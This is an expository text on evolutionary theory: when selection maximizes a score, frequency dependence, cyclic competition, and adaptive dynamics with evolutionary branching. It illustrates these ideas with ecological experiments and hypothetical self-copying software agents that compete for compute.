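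Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, found the same pattern in the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard model of competition in ecology. In these equations, each type has an intrinsic growth rate, which competitors reduce in proportion to their number. If evolution changes only the intrinsic growth rate, it maximizes both that rate and the population's abundance. If it also changes how strongly competitors affect an individual, it maximizes abundance and may lower the intrinsic growth rate. The S agents are an example, because copying fast makes an agent more sensitive to a shortage of compute. If the strength of competition depends on the traits of both rivals, so that two types may interfere with each other less than each does with itself, evolution generally maximizes neither.

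Selection can also maximize a less intuitive score. In a model that ecologists use to study chaotic fluctuations, a population multiplies each year by a·f^b, where f falls from 1 towards 0 as crowding increases. A type with a large a does well in good years, and one with a small b copes well in bad years. Metz and colleagues show that selection maximizes ln(a)/b, even when population sizes fluctuate. A type that multiplies tenfold in an empty environment with b = 2 scores 1.15, so it loses to one that multiplies only fivefold with b = 1, which scores 1.61. The score leaves out how much each individual burdens the shared environment, so a wasteful type does as well as a frugal one with the same a and b.

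### One life history, six kinds of crowding

Metz and colleagues used a simple model of when an animal should mature to test how much the details of crowding matter. Juveniles and adults die at different constant rates. Juveniles become adults at age T and then reproduce at rate T − 1, so an animal that waits longer has more offspring per unit of time but a greater risk of dying before it has any. The researchers let crowding act in six ways. It could raise all death rates equally, raise only the adult or only the juvenile death rate, reduce reproduction, or delay maturity by a fixed time or by a fixed proportion.

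In each of the six cases, selection maximizes one of three quantities. If crowding raises all death rates equally, selection maximizes r. If crowding raises adult deaths, reduces reproduction or adds a fixed delay, selection maximizes R0. In the remaining two cases, it maximizes ln(b/d)/T, where b and d are the adult birth and death rates and all three values are measured in an empty environment.

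The table shows the ages at maturity that their formulas predict an observer would find in the field if juveniles die at a rate of 0.25 in an empty environment. It leaves out the case where crowding acts through adult deaths. In that case, the adult death rate stays at about 1.15 and the age at maturity at 5, whatever the adult death rate would be in an empty environment.

| Effect of crowding | What selection maximizes | Age at maturity if adults die at 0.4 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
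|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all death rates equally | r | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Reduces reproduction | R0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Delays maturity by a fixed time | R0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Delays maturity in proportion | Log birth–death ratio divided by T | 6.1 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Raises juvenile deaths | Log birth–death ratio divided by T | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Across species, animals with higher adult mortality would mature later, earlier or at the same age, depending on the kind of crowding. Knowing the optimization principle does not settle which. The last two rows have the same principle but opposite predictions, and the first and last rows have different principles but identical predictions. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes*, conclude that an optimization principle has no relationship to the features it predicts, and that it is a technical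 convenience that generally has no further biological meaning.

Epidemiologists define R0 as the number of new infections that one case causes in an otherwise uninfected population. According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, it was long close to dogma that pathogens evolve to maximize R0. This is correct in one of their models, because crowding acts only by lowering the hosts' birth rate. In another, fighting by healthy hosts raises the death rate of healthy and infected hosts alike, and selection optimizes a quantity other than R0.

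In this invented example, the strain with the higher R0 loses. Suppose uninfected hosts have a birth rate of 5 and a basic death rate of 1, and fighting raises every host's death rate by an amount equal to the density of healthy hosts. A mild strain has a transmission rate of 2 and adds 1 to the death rate of an infected host. A severe strain has a transmission rate of 3.5 and adds 5. Without the disease, the host density would be 4, which gives the severe strain an R0 of 1.4 and the mild strain 1.33. But the mild strain can persist with only 2 healthy hosts per unit of area, while the severe strain needs 2.4, so the mild strain wins. At high density, fights kill so many infected hosts that the severe strain's extra deaths matter less. R0 is calculated at that high density, but the strains compete after the disease has thinned out the hosts, when the extra deaths matter more.

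If the infected hosts start fights too, Gyllenberg and colleagues show that no score predicts the winner for every set of strains. Each strain then affects the others through both the density of healthy hosts and the density of infected ones, and no single number can represent both.

### Recognizing a score from invasions alone

The 1996 theorem assumes that the theorist has formulas for growth rates and environments, but someone who ran competitions between agents might know only which types can invade which. Gyllenberg and Service proved in 2011 that this information can be enough to tell whether selection maximizes something, and Gyllenberg and colleagues explain the result.

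For selection to maximize a score, invasions must follow an order, as numbers do. If Y can invade X, X must not be able to invade Y. There must be no pair in which each type keeps the other out, and no cycle in which X loses to Y, Y loses to Z and Z loses to X, even if some of the steps are ties. For a short list of types, these requirements are sufficient because the experimenter can rank the types from worst to best and number them. Gyllenberg and Service proved that they are also sufficient for continuous traits such as copying speed, under mild technical assumptions, chiefly that invasion fitness changes smoothly as either the resident's or the mutant's trait changes.

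A pairwise invasibility plot charts which mutants can invade which residents, and it shows whether the requirements hold. If the plot is flipped over its diagonal, every plus must land on a minus. If two types tie, their columns must have the same pattern of pluses and minuses. Agents with copying speeds of 0.8 and 1.25 tie because each leaves 11.5 percent of the compute free when it is the resident, so any third agent that can invade one can invade the other.

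The test is much better at ruling out a score than at confirming one. A single cycle, or a single pair of types that can each invade the other, proves that no optimization principle exists. If a hundred competitions turn up no such case, we know only that those types can be ranked, and the next design may not fit the ranking.

### Why optimization models work so often

Biologists often explain traits with optimization models. They choose a quantity, such as bone strength or the rate at which an animal gathers energy, assume that evolution maximizes it within physical limits, and compare the result with real animals. These models generally appear to work rather well. Gyllenberg and colleagues, who call the method basically flawed, treat its success as a paradox that needs explaining.

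Their explanation is that every ESS maximizes invasion fitness in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures the environment of a population already at its ESS can find the type that does best there and will correctly predict the type that is present, even without an optimization principle. For example, someone who found 10 percent of the compute free on machines full of S agents could calculate that the best copying speed at that level is 1 and would find that S copies at that speed.

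The method fails when conditions change. Suppose the owners buy so many machines that compute is never short, and start deleting agents at random to control their numbers. Selection now maximizes r, which peaks at speed 2.5 among the same family of designs, so evolution moves from speed 1 to speed 2.5. The earlier prediction was accurate for the old conditions but did not indicate this change. Gyllenberg and colleagues make the same point about fishing rules and global warming. An optimization model may describe a fish population well today but be of little use for predicting how new rules will change it, because the fish will also change their environment.

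The quantity that an optimization model maximizes may also be a poor stand-in for fitness. Gathering more energy usually helps an animal, but perhaps not if it has to feed where predators can see it. The model therefore assumes that its quantity tracks fitness in the conditions under study, and a good match with observed behaviour is some evidence for that assumption, but only in those conditions.

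### How often the conditions hold

Theorists in this field agree that true optimization principles are unusual. Metz and colleagues called having such a principle "a rather special property" and wrote that selection for r or R0 alone is considerably rarer. They suspected that these principles appear so often in the literature because modellers, knowingly or not, shape their models to produce them. Gyllenberg and colleagues likewise attribute this to a preference for simplifications that make the mathematics easier, and they warn against assuming that optimization is the norm in nature. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren (2013), in *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories*, write that most forms of population regulation rule out an optimization principle.

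Rueffler and colleagues listed sixteen exceptions, each a way to arrange the evolving traits and the effects of crowding in a life cycle so that selection maximizes something. They challenged readers either to find another or to prove the list complete. In one simple case, every effect of crowding depends on a single quantity, such as one scarce resource, and more of it never hurts at any stage of the life cycle.

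Rohr and Loeuille suggest that a trait that affects only fertility or survival, and not how individuals compete, could evolve towards a maximum of both growth rate and abundance. Some plant defences may trade growth against competitive ability and so maximize only abundance. Body size is a poor candidate for optimization because it affects growth, competition and who eats whom. They expect optimization to fail in most cases, particularly for the traits that matter most to ecologists.

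These judgements rest mainly on mathematics, and none comes from a count of natural populations. An exact maximization principle requires a coincidence that a model chosen at random would almost never have. Natural populations could still come close to having one where a single shortage outweighs everything else. An approximate score would then rank very different types correctly but be unreliable among types with similar scores, because smaller influences decide the outcome between them.

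## Competitions in which no type is best

A score can predict every winner only if the types can be ranked from worst to best. Agents that compete for free compute can be ranked this way. The ranking can disappear when agents help their own type, harm another or attract enemies as they become common, because which of two types is better may then depend on which is already established. Biologists call this frequency dependence. They used the term loosely for a long time, until Metz and Geritz defined it exactly in 2016. Their definition shows the ways a ranking can fail.

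### A ranking by who invades whom

The term "frequency dependence" comes from population genetics. Textbooks in that field start with a fixed fitness for each genotype, then let the ratios between fitnesses change with the genotypes' frequencies. Metz and Geritz point out that fixed ratios are appropriate for a population of limited size only if crowding reduces every genotype's reproduction by the same factor, as indiscriminate killing would. Ecologists adopted the term for organisms with more complicated lives, for which that condition rarely holds.

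Whether the gap between two types stays fixed also depends on how it is measured. When owners limit the number of agents by deleting them at random, the daily growth rates of F and S agents fall by the same amount, so F's rate stays 0.6 higher however many agents there are. But F's lifetime reproduction, R0, is 0.4 times that of S without deletion and about 1.5 times that of S when each agent is deleted at a rate of 1 per day. Researchers using different measures could therefore disagree about whether this case is frequency dependent. The two measures always agree on whether a type grows, so Metz and Geritz use only the sign of the growth rate.

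Fitness is called frequency independent when the types can be ranked by who invades whom. Gyllenberg and Service proved that such a ranking can be expressed as a score, so fitness is frequency independent in a model exactly when the model has an optimization principle. The ranking can break down in three ways: two types can each invade the other, neither can invade the other, or three types beat one another in a cycle.

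### Pairs without a winner

Suppose that security filters learn to recognize whichever type of agent they encounter most often. Let p be Y's share of a population of X and Y agents, and suppose that Y outgrows X by 0.2 − 0.3p per day. Y then grows faster by 0.2 per day when it is rare, and X grows faster by 0.1 per day when Y makes up nearly the whole population. Each type can therefore invade the other, and the mixture settles where their growth rates are equal, with two thirds of the agents of type Y. No fixed score for each type can always rank the invader higher, because it would have to rank Y above X and X above Y.

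Metz and Geritz call such a mixture a protected dimorphism, because each type recovers whenever it becomes rare. The two types in the example started out different, but a single type that evolves gradually can also split into such a pair.

The opposite happens when agents do better among their own type. Suppose that agents trade services, and that X and Y use incompatible protocols. Y outgrows X by 0.3p − 0.1 per day, where p is Y's share of the population. A lone Y agent among X residents finds no partners, so its type declines at 0.1 per day. A lone X agent among Y residents has the same problem, and its type declines at 0.2 per day. Neither type can invade the other, so the first to arrive stays, which ecologists call a priority effect. Both types are evolutionarily stable strategies. Giving X and Y equal scores would be wrong, because a rare type holds steady among residents with the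 same score, and each of these types declines when rare.

The difference is zero when Y's share is one third. A company that released enough Y agents at once to exceed that share would win the whole market, although a single Y agent would fail. The result depends on history and the size of the release, which are not properties of the agents' design.

### A cycle of three

Suppose three types of agent compete as in rock-paper-scissors, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When rare, each type grows at 0.2 per day in a population of the type it beats and shrinks at 0.1 per day in a population of the type that beats it.

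| Mutant | Resident A | Resident B | Resident C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Every pair has a clear winner, but no score ψ can predict all three winners, because it would need ψ(A) > ψ(B) > ψ(C) > ψ(A), and no number is greater than itself. If the machines all ran A and engineers introduced the other types one at a time, C would replace A, B would replace C, and A could then be reintroduced and replace B. After three successful invasions, the machines would all be running A again.

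If all three are present together, the outcome depends on how they affect one another in a mixture. The standard model is the replicator equation, in which a type's share x grows at the type's own growth rate f minus the population's average growth rate. For A,

dx_A/dt = x_A(f_A − f̄), with f_A = 0.2x_B − 0.1x_C,

and the equations for B and C have the same form. Subtracting the average f̄ keeps the shares adding up to 1, as crowding would if it slowed all types equally. With shares of a third each, every type has the same growth rate, so nothing changes.

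The product of the three shares shows that the population also moves towards that point. Adding up the growth rates of the shares gives the growth rate of their product:

0.1(1 − 3Q), where Q = x_A x_B + x_B x_C + x_C x_A.

Q reaches its maximum of one third only when the shares are equal, so the product rises until A, B and C each have a third of the population. If A starts with 80 percent and the others with 10 percent each, C's share at first grows at about 0.13 per day while B's shrinks at 0.08. B then gains from the spread of C, and A later gains from the spread of B. Close to equal shares, a full cycle takes about 73 days, and each swing is about 30 percent as large as the one before.

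So selection increases a quantity, but that quantity is a property of the whole mixture. It doesn't rank the types, and it is zero whenever one of the three is missing.

If each type gains 0.1 against its victim and loses 0.2 against its conqueror, the sign of the product's growth rate reverses. The population spirals outwards, and A, C and B dominate it in turn. Each spell of dominance lasts about twice as long as the last, because the next type to rise has had longer to become rare. In the equation, shares can shrink forever without reaching zero, but real agents come in whole numbers. A type that declines at 0.2 per day for 50 days falls to about 1 in 22,000 of its former numbers, so in a pool of 10,000 agents it would be gone. The type that survives is the one that the first type to disappear used to beat. If A disappears first, for example, B no longer has a conqueror and replaces C.

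When gains and losses are exactly equal, the product stays constant and the shares cycle forever without settling or spreading out. Schreiber and Killingback (2013) list this kind of constant cycling between strategies, known as Red Queen dynamics, among the biological problems that theorists have studied with the game.

### When a single number describes the environment

Metz and Geritz summarize an earlier definition, from a 1998 paper by Heino, Metz and Kaitala, that classified such cases by the number of quantities through which competitors affect one another. It distinguished four grades. In classical frequency independence, crowding kills individuals regardless of type. In trivial frequency dependence, a single number describes everything in the environment that affects growth. Frequency dependence is weak if more numbers are needed, and strong if the extra numbers give rare types an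 advantage.

The definitions classify the competition for compute between agents F and S differently. When a fraction C of the compute is free, F outgrows S by C − 0.4. This difference changes with crowding, so the classical grade does not apply. But it depends only on C, so the case is trivially frequency dependent in Heino, Metz and Kaitala's terms. Under the 2016 definition it is frequency independent, because every design can be ranked by its ratio of loss rate to copying speed.

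The newer definition is looser in that one number has to determine only whether a type grows, not how fast, but stricter in that a rise in the number must never turn a growing type into a declining one. Without the second requirement, a cycle is possible even when a single number describes the environment, because an environment that is good for one type may be bad for another. In the cycle above, B grows in the environment that C creates and declines in A's, while C grows in A's environment and declines in B's. No single ordering of the environments from bad to good fits both types.

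Metz and Geritz argue, with some simplifying assumptions, that when one number describes the environment, each pair of types almost always has a clear winner. But such an environment cannot support the three-way coexistence in the replicator example. By the limit that Kisdi and Geritz describe, three types that settle at constant numbers must together affect at least three features of the environment.

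### Almost a ranking

Because exact rankings are so rare in realistic models, Metz and Geritz also define a near miss. Confusingly, they call it weak frequency dependence, a name that Heino, Metz and Kaitala had used for something else. When a ranking exists, the growth rate of a rare Y among X residents can be written as

s(Y|X) = f(Y, X)(ψ(Y) − ψ(X)),

where ψ is the score and f is always positive. Frequency dependence is weak if the true growth rates are close to some formula of this kind. Closeness covers the slopes and curvatures of the growth rates as well as their values. A small bump in the wrong place could otherwise change where evolution stops.

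Suppose a design's score is minus the square of the difference between its copying speed and some best speed. Suppose a rare design's growth rate is its score minus the resident's, plus a tenth of the squared difference between their speeds. If one design is a unit too fast and another is a unit too slow, their scores are equal and their speeds differ by two units. Each therefore grows at a rate of 0.4 when rare among the other, so they can coexist. A design with the best speed grows at 1.1 when rare among either of them, while either of them has a growth rate of −0.9 when rare among designs with the best speed.

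In this example, two designs can coexist only if one is too fast and the other too slow by nearly the same amount. If one is a unit too fast, the other must be about 0.8 to 1.2 units too slow. Metz and Geritz prove that this is typical when frequency dependence is weak enough and the score is a smooth function with a few distinct peaks. Some pairs may coexist, but further mutations almost surely bring the population back to a single type, and evolution ends near a peak of the score. The theorem gives no figure for "weak enough", which depends on the model. Metz and Geritz also have no general method for finding the approximate score, so a modeller may know that one exists without being able to calculate it.

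### Yeast that loses to its ancestors

Because of cycles, each new type in a lineage could beat the one before it, yet the latest could still lose to the original ancestor. Paquin and Adams reported this in 1983 for yeast grown in continuous cultures with little glucose. Each clone they isolated beat its immediate predecessor, but later clones did not always beat the founding strain. They attributed the decline to interactions between mutations that had each been beneficial when it arose.

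In *Physiological Characterization of Adaptive Clones in Evolving Populations of the Yeast*, Adams, Paquin and colleagues (1985) inferred the clones' place in the succession by tracking cells resistant to the drug cycloheximide, which was absent from the culture. Resistant mutants build up slowly until a fitter mutant, usually one without resistance, spreads and displaces them. Each sudden drop in resistant cells therefore marks an adaptive change, and the researchers counted seven in just over 260 generations.

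Paquin and Adams reported four takeovers in 245 generations for yeast with one set of chromosomes and six in 305 for yeast with two. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, object that this is too many. The strongest beneficial mutations known in such cultures give an advantage of about 30 percent, and in a population of 4 billion cells they need at least 150 generations to take over. Four complete takeovers in a row would need about 600 generations. Buskirk and colleagues conclude that several lineages were spreading at once and that the clones were probably cousins, not ancestors and descendants. Their objection is about timing, so the contests between the clones are still evidence that competition among contemporaries need not follow a ranking.

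The line of descent was better established in their own experiment. They had grown about 600 yeast populations for 1,000 generations, diluting each one about a thousandfold every day and freezing samples along the way. In one population, a clone from generation 1,000 lost to the ancestor. They thawed clones from generations 0, 335 and 1,000, mixed them in pairs at several starting proportions and tracked the mixtures for 50 generations. The middle clone was 3.8 percent fitter than the ancestor, and the last was 1.2 percent fitter than the middle one. If these gains added up, the last clone would have been about 5 percent fitter than the ancestor, but it often lost to the ancestor.

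The explanation was a virus that lives inside the yeast cells and passes only to their offspring. It produces a toxin that kills other yeast, and it makes its host immune to the toxin. The middle clone had lost the toxin but kept the immunity, and the last clone had lost both. When the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor, the last clone beat the ancestor by 4.3 percent at every starting proportion.

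Selection had acted on the yeast and on the virus at the same time. Yeast cells with better genes outgrew others, while inside each cell, viruses that made no toxin outcompeted those that did. To show the competition among viruses, the team put both kinds into the same cells and bred them through seven single-cell bottlenecks, which left the cells little chance to compete with one another. All the lines lost the ability to kill. Toxin was useless while every neighbour was immune, and cells no longer needed immunity once the toxin was gone.

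*Failure to progress* (Greig and Ono, 2021), a commentary on the experiment, compares the result to rock–paper–scissors. In Metz and Geritz's terms, the competition between the last clone and the ancestor is a priority effect. The last clone wins if it starts above a certain share of the mixture, because there is then less toxin. A few ancestral cells therefore could not invade a population of the last clone, and the lineage would not return to its starting point unless someone added many ancestral cells. The result still breaks the ranking, since the middle clone can invade the ancestor and the last clone can invade the middle one, but the last clone cannot invade the ancestor.

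### Three bacteria in flasks and on plates

In 2002, a team at Stanford and Yale built a cycle from three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Strain C makes a toxin, strain S is sensitive to it and strain R is resistant. C kills S. S outgrows R, because resistance alters proteins that the cell also uses to take up nutrients. R outgrows C, because carrying the toxin genes slows C's growth. Over a day in liquid, R went through 0.59 times as many doublings as S and 1.91 times as many as C.

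The team grew all three together for a week, or about 66 generations, in three settings with three replicates each. One was a shaken flask, from which they moved a small sample to fresh liquid every day. Another was a plate of solid growth medium. Each day they pressed the plate on velvet to copy its pattern of colonies to a fresh plate. The third used the same kind of plate, but the team pressed each one several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

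On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant as patches of C advanced into S and patches of R advanced into C. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, S and C fell below detectable levels and only R persisted. Living on a surface was therefore not enough for all three to coexist; cells also had to keep the same neighbours. The team stopped after a week because resistant mutants had begun to arise from S cells, so the experiment gives little evidence about what would happen over hundreds of generations.

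Their computer model, a grid of 250 by 250 sites, showed the same contrast and why mixing does such harm. In the runs they illustrated, a C cell died with probability 1/3 whenever the program picked its site. For an S cell the probability was 1/4, plus 3/4 of the fraction of neighbouring sites that C held. C therefore has the advantage over S only where it holds more than a ninth of the neighbourhood. In a mixed population, a few C cells are spread too thinly to reach a ninth, while abundant C kills S everywhere at once. R then replaces C, because S, the type that beats R, is gone. On the grid with local contact, each cell has eight neighbours, so a single C cell makes up an eighth of the neighbourhood of the S cell beside it, which is enough to give C the advantage there.

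Real organisms move about, which models of fixed populations leave out. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007) study the effect of this movement in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*. For software agents, the counterpart of movement is where copies can go. Agents that can start a copy on any machine in a network resemble the bacteria in the flask more than those on the undisturbed plate.

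### How common these patterns are

Greig and Ono describe circular competition as common in nature, both between and within species. Buskirk and colleagues also cite many examples among types that live at the same time, but say that their yeast is the only case that has arisen along a single line of descent. The conditions for more such cases were not rare in their experiment. Of 142 populations with the same ancestor, about half had lost or weakened their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had also lost immunity. They ran the full set of contests between generations in only one population, so these figures show how often the conditions arose, not how often a descendant would have lost to an ancestor.

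A much longer experiment had the opposite result. *E. coli* populations in a constant environment improved more and more slowly over 20,000 generations, as measured in contests with their ancestor. One possible reason was that later bacteria were still beating their recent predecessors by wide margins, but that these gains no longer helped them against the ancestor. To test this, de Visser and Lenski (2002), in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI*, set samples from every thousandth generation against marked clones from five points in the experiment. The gains over four intervals of 5,000 generations added up to what a consistent ranking predicts, so the bacteria really were improving more slowly.

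Frequency dependence in the loose sense is much more common. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, put five beneficial mutations from the same long experiment into the ancestral strain, singly and in pairs. They ran 35 contests at starting shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent. In about 80 percent of the contests, the size of the advantage changed with the starting share, and it usually shrank as the mutant became more common.

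Part of the reason is that the bacteria get a limited amount of glucose each day. Suppose the ancestor grows at 0.60 per hour and the mutant at 0.66, and the glucose lasts eight hours when the ancestor is in the majority. The mutant then gains 0.48 on the researchers' logarithmic scale. When the mutant is in the majority, the glucose runs out after about 7.3 hours, and the gain is 0.44. The mutant's advantage shrinks but cannot become negative, so this effect alone does not change the ranking.

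In at least two of the 35 contests, the advantage changed sign, so that each strain could invade the other. Ascensao and colleagues conclude that some other interaction must be responsible. They also found that predictions based on contests with a common opponent were often wrong about the result when two strains met directly, typically by around 20 percentage points. These errors could reverse the predicted winner between strains of similar fitness, though they are not cycles. A developer who tested each new agent only against a standard opponent would run the same risk.

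## Gradual evolution that stops at a fitness minimum or never settles

The contests described so far were between a few distinct types, but a trait such as copying speed can also change gradually, as a slightly different mutant replaces its parent type, is replaced by one of its own mutants, and so on. The theory of such sequences, adaptive dynamics, uses invasion fitness to predict which way a trait moves and where it stops. Even when each mutant does better than the type it replaces, the population can end up at a trait value where any nearby mutant would do better than the residents.

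### Which way a trait moves

The selection gradient is the slope of the fitness landscape at the resident's own trait value. Residents have a growth rate of zero, so if the slope is positive, mutants with slightly higher trait values grow in number and mutants with slightly lower values decline. Metz and Geritz note that when the mutational step is small enough and the slope is not zero, a mutant that can invade also replaces the resident. The proofs cover only models written as ordinary differential equations, but they expect the result to hold much more widely. Each replacement changes the landscape and the selection gradient.

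Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The dynamical theory of coevolution*, derived the speed of this movement from the births and deaths of individuals. Their result for one trait x, known as the canonical equation, is

dx/dt = ½ μσ²N g,

where μ is the fraction of births that produce a mutant, σ² is the variance of the mutations' sizes, N is the number of residents and g is the selection gradient.

The equation follows from how often mutants succeed and how far each success moves the trait. If residents reproduce at rate b, mutants appear at rate μbN. A mutant with a small advantage f escapes accidental extinction with probability f/b, so successful mutants appear at rate μbN × f/b = μNf. A mutation of size z has an advantage of about gz and moves the trait by z if it succeeds, so it contributes μNgz² to the average movement. The average of z² over all mutations is σ², but half of all mutations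 go in the wrong direction and die out, which explains the ½.

Large populations evolve faster because they produce more mutants. When only one trait evolves, mutation affects only the speed of evolution, but when several evolve together it can also affect the direction, because a mutation that improves one trait may tend to change another.

The equation describes an average path, and individual histories can depart from it. Dieckmann and Law simulated the body sizes of a predator and its prey, starting ten runs from each of several points. Runs from the same starting point usually diverged slightly but ended in the same place. When they started near the boundary between two possible endpoints, they split permanently into two groups, which no single average path can represent.

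### Reaching a point and staying there

Evolution slows as the slope flattens. A trait value at which the slope is zero is a singular point. Geritz and colleagues showed that whether evolution leads to a singular point and whether the point resists invasion are separate questions. If x and y are the distances of the resident and the mutant from the singular point, the mutant's growth rate close to it is approximately

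½(y − x)(by − ax),

where a and b are constants that depend on the ecology. When the resident is at the singular point, x is zero and the mutant's growth rate is ½by². No nearby mutant can invade if b is negative, and all of them can if b is positive. When the resident is somewhere else, the selection gradient is ½(b − a)x. It points back towards the singular point if a is larger than b. A population can therefore evolve towards a point where b is positive, as long as a is larger still.

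In the model of agents that share free compute, a is 0.6 and b is −0.6 at copying speed 1. Whenever an optimization principle exists, a equals −b, so a point that attracts evolution also resists invaders. Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues (2001), in *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games in the Unified Perspective of Adaptive Dynamics*, show that a point can have one property without the other when success depends in a more general way on which types are present. People who know evolution mainly from optimization models may not notice that they are relying on both properties.

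### A population that climbs into a valley

Suppose agents differ in the length of the jobs they take, and let x measure how far an agent's preferred length is from the most common one. The carrying capacity K(x) is the number of agents that the market supports if all of them have trait x. It is highest at 0 and falls off as a bell curve with width 2. Agents that prefer similar jobs compete more strongly, and the strength of competition, α, falls off with the distance between their traits as a bell curve with width 1. In the standard competition model, as Doebeli and Ispolatov (2013) set it out in *Symmetric competition as a general model for single-species adaptive dynamics*, a mutant y among residents x grows at

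1 − α(x, y)K(x)/K(y)

times the intrinsic growth rate.

If the residents are at 1, a mutant at 0.9 grows at 0.028 and a mutant at 1.1 declines at 0.021. The population moves step by step towards 0, where the carrying capacity is highest but fitness is at a minimum. When the residents are at 0, a mutant at 0.5 faces 88 percent of the competition that they face and has 97 percent of their carrying capacity, so it grows at 1 − 0.88/0.97, or about 0.09. A mutant at −0.5 grows at the same rate.

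This is possible because the fitness landscape changes as the residents evolve. With residents at 1, the lowest point is at 1.33, and the residents are on the slope that rises towards 0. With residents at 0.5, the lowest point is at 0.67. Each step takes the population uphill, but the lowest point also moves towards 0 and meets the population there.

A mutant at 0.5 coexists with the residents instead of replacing them, because agents at 0 grow at 0.14 when they are rare among agents at 0.5. A mutant at −0.5 can then join them, growing at 0.16. Once both mutant types are established, the type at 0 declines and disappears, even though it has the highest carrying capacity of any type and theirs are slightly lower. Together, the two mutant types number about 21 percent more than the type at 0 did.

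If competition instead has a width of 3, even agents with quite different preferences compete strongly. The population still moves to 0, but it stays there. A mutant at 0.5 faces 98.6 percent of the competition that residents face but has 97 percent of their capacity, so it declines at a rate of about 0.018.

| Mutant and residents | Competition width 1 | Competition width 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant at 0.9, residents at 1 | +0.028 | +0.024 |
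| Mutant at 0.5, residents at 0 | +0.089 | −0.018 |
| Mutant at 0, residents at −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.065 | +0.018 |
| Mutant at 1, residents at −0.5 and 0.5 | +0.175 | −0.055 |

The last two rows illustrate a general result from Geritz and colleagues. When two types lie on either side of a singular point that nearby mutants can invade, only mutants outside the pair can spread, so the two types move further apart. This splitting of one evolving type into two that coexist and diverge is called evolutionary branching. When the two types lie on either side of a singular point that resists invasion, only mutants between them can spread, and the population eventually becomes a single type again.

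In this model, carrying capacity determines where the population evolves to, and the population splits, or branches, there if the competition function is narrower than the carrying capacity function. Doebeli and Ispolatov point out that branching generally becomes more likely when more traits evolve together, as they had found earlier for symmetric competition. Branching needs a fitness minimum in only one direction of trait space, and each extra trait adds directions.

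Evolution by small steps never reaches some evolutionarily stable strategies. Theorists call such a point a Garden of Eden. Suppose that the curves for carrying capacity and competition are both turned upside down near 0, so that carrying capacity is lowest at 0 and agents harm unlike agents more than similar ones. A mutant at 0.5 among residents at 0 declines at a rate of about 0.1, so a population at 0 resists invasion. But among residents at 0.5, a mutant at 0.6 grows and one at 0.4 declines, so a population that starts anywhere else moves away from 0.

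### Where the splitting stops

Types that affect one another only through the free share of compute cannot coexist, so evolution among them never branches. Geritz and colleagues examined a model with three habitats of equal size, each favouring a different trait value. Survival in each habitat follows a bell curve centred on the favoured value, and the survivors get places there at random.

The result depends on how far apart the favoured values are, measured in widths of the bell curve. If neighbouring values are less than 1.22 widths apart, evolution ends with one generalist adapted to the middle habitat. Between 1.22 and 2.10 widths, the generalist splits into two types that remain stable. For example, a mutant population half a width away from the generalist shrinks by about 4 percent a generation at a separation of 1 and grows by about 6 percent at a separation of 1.5.

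Beyond 2.10 the population splits again and ends with a specialist in each habitat. It first passes through a stage with a specialist for one of the outer habitats and a broader type that uses the other two. Chance decides which outer habitat gets its specialist first, but the final outcome is the same either way.

### Bacteria that split and stayed split

The best-known evidence of one type becoming two comes from the long-term experiment with *E. coli*, which follows twelve populations. In one of them, two lineages diverged around generation 6,500. Researchers named them L and S after the size of their colonies. L grows faster on glucose, the only food the environment was designed to have, while S is better at using acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release when they consume glucose.

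Mickaël Le Gac, Dominique Schneider and colleagues reported in 2012 that the two lineages had coexisted for more than 30,000 generations. L and S clones from the same generation could generally each increase when rare. Across generations, L clones could invade both earlier and later S clones, but S clones could invade only earlier L clones. The balance therefore depended on both lineages continuing to evolve.

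Benjamin Good, Michael Desai and colleagues sequenced samples from all twelve populations up to generation 60,000 and reported in 2017 that two lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations in nine of them.

This is good evidence that a single type can split under constant conditions and that the resulting types can persist, but weaker evidence for the route the theory describes. Jessica Plucain and colleagues found in 2014 that three mutations together were enough to let S invade and coexist with L, and that these mutations substantially changed metabolism. The ancestor may have split through a few large changes without first evolving in small steps to a fitness minimum.

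### Traits that never settle

When a single trait evolves in small steps, there is a fixed function of the trait that always increases, even when the types cannot be ranked. Doebeli and Ispolatov prove this by integrating the selection gradient along the trait axis to get the function. In the competition model, it follows the logarithm of the carrying capacity. The function predicts which way a population of one type will evolve, but the population may split when it reaches the maximum, so the function is not an optimization principle.

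The hill's height need not correspond to anything an observer would count. Suppose agents with higher trait values compete better, so that the selection gradient in the example rises by 0.5 everywhere. The top of the hill moves from 0 to 2, while the carrying capacity is still highest at 0. Evolution also climbs hills of this kind in Rohr and Loeuille's models of asymmetric competition, where neither growth rate nor abundance reaches a maximum.

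With two or more traits there may be no fixed hill to climb, because the sum of the gradients between two combinations of traits may depend on the route taken. A population could go uphill around a loop and return to where it started. Doebeli and Ispolatov show that a fixed hill exists only if, for every pair of traits, the resident's value of the first changes selection on the second by exactly as much as the resident's value of the second changes selection on the first. Symmetric competition meets this condition for any number of traits, and small-step evolution then climbs towards a peak of carrying capacity.

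They also constructed an asymmetric example in which two traits never settle. With their parameter values, the traits change according to

dx₁/dt = −x₂ + 0.1x₁ − 2x₁³
dx₂/dt = x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 2x₂³.

A high x₁ pushes x₂ up, and a high x₂ pushes x₁ down, so the pair of values moves in a circle. The terms with 0.1 push the population away from the centre and the cubed terms pull it back, so it ends up circling at a distance of about 0.26, even though the carrying capacity is highest at the centre. The two researchers did not try to justify these functions biologically, so the example proves only that a single species can cycle in this way.

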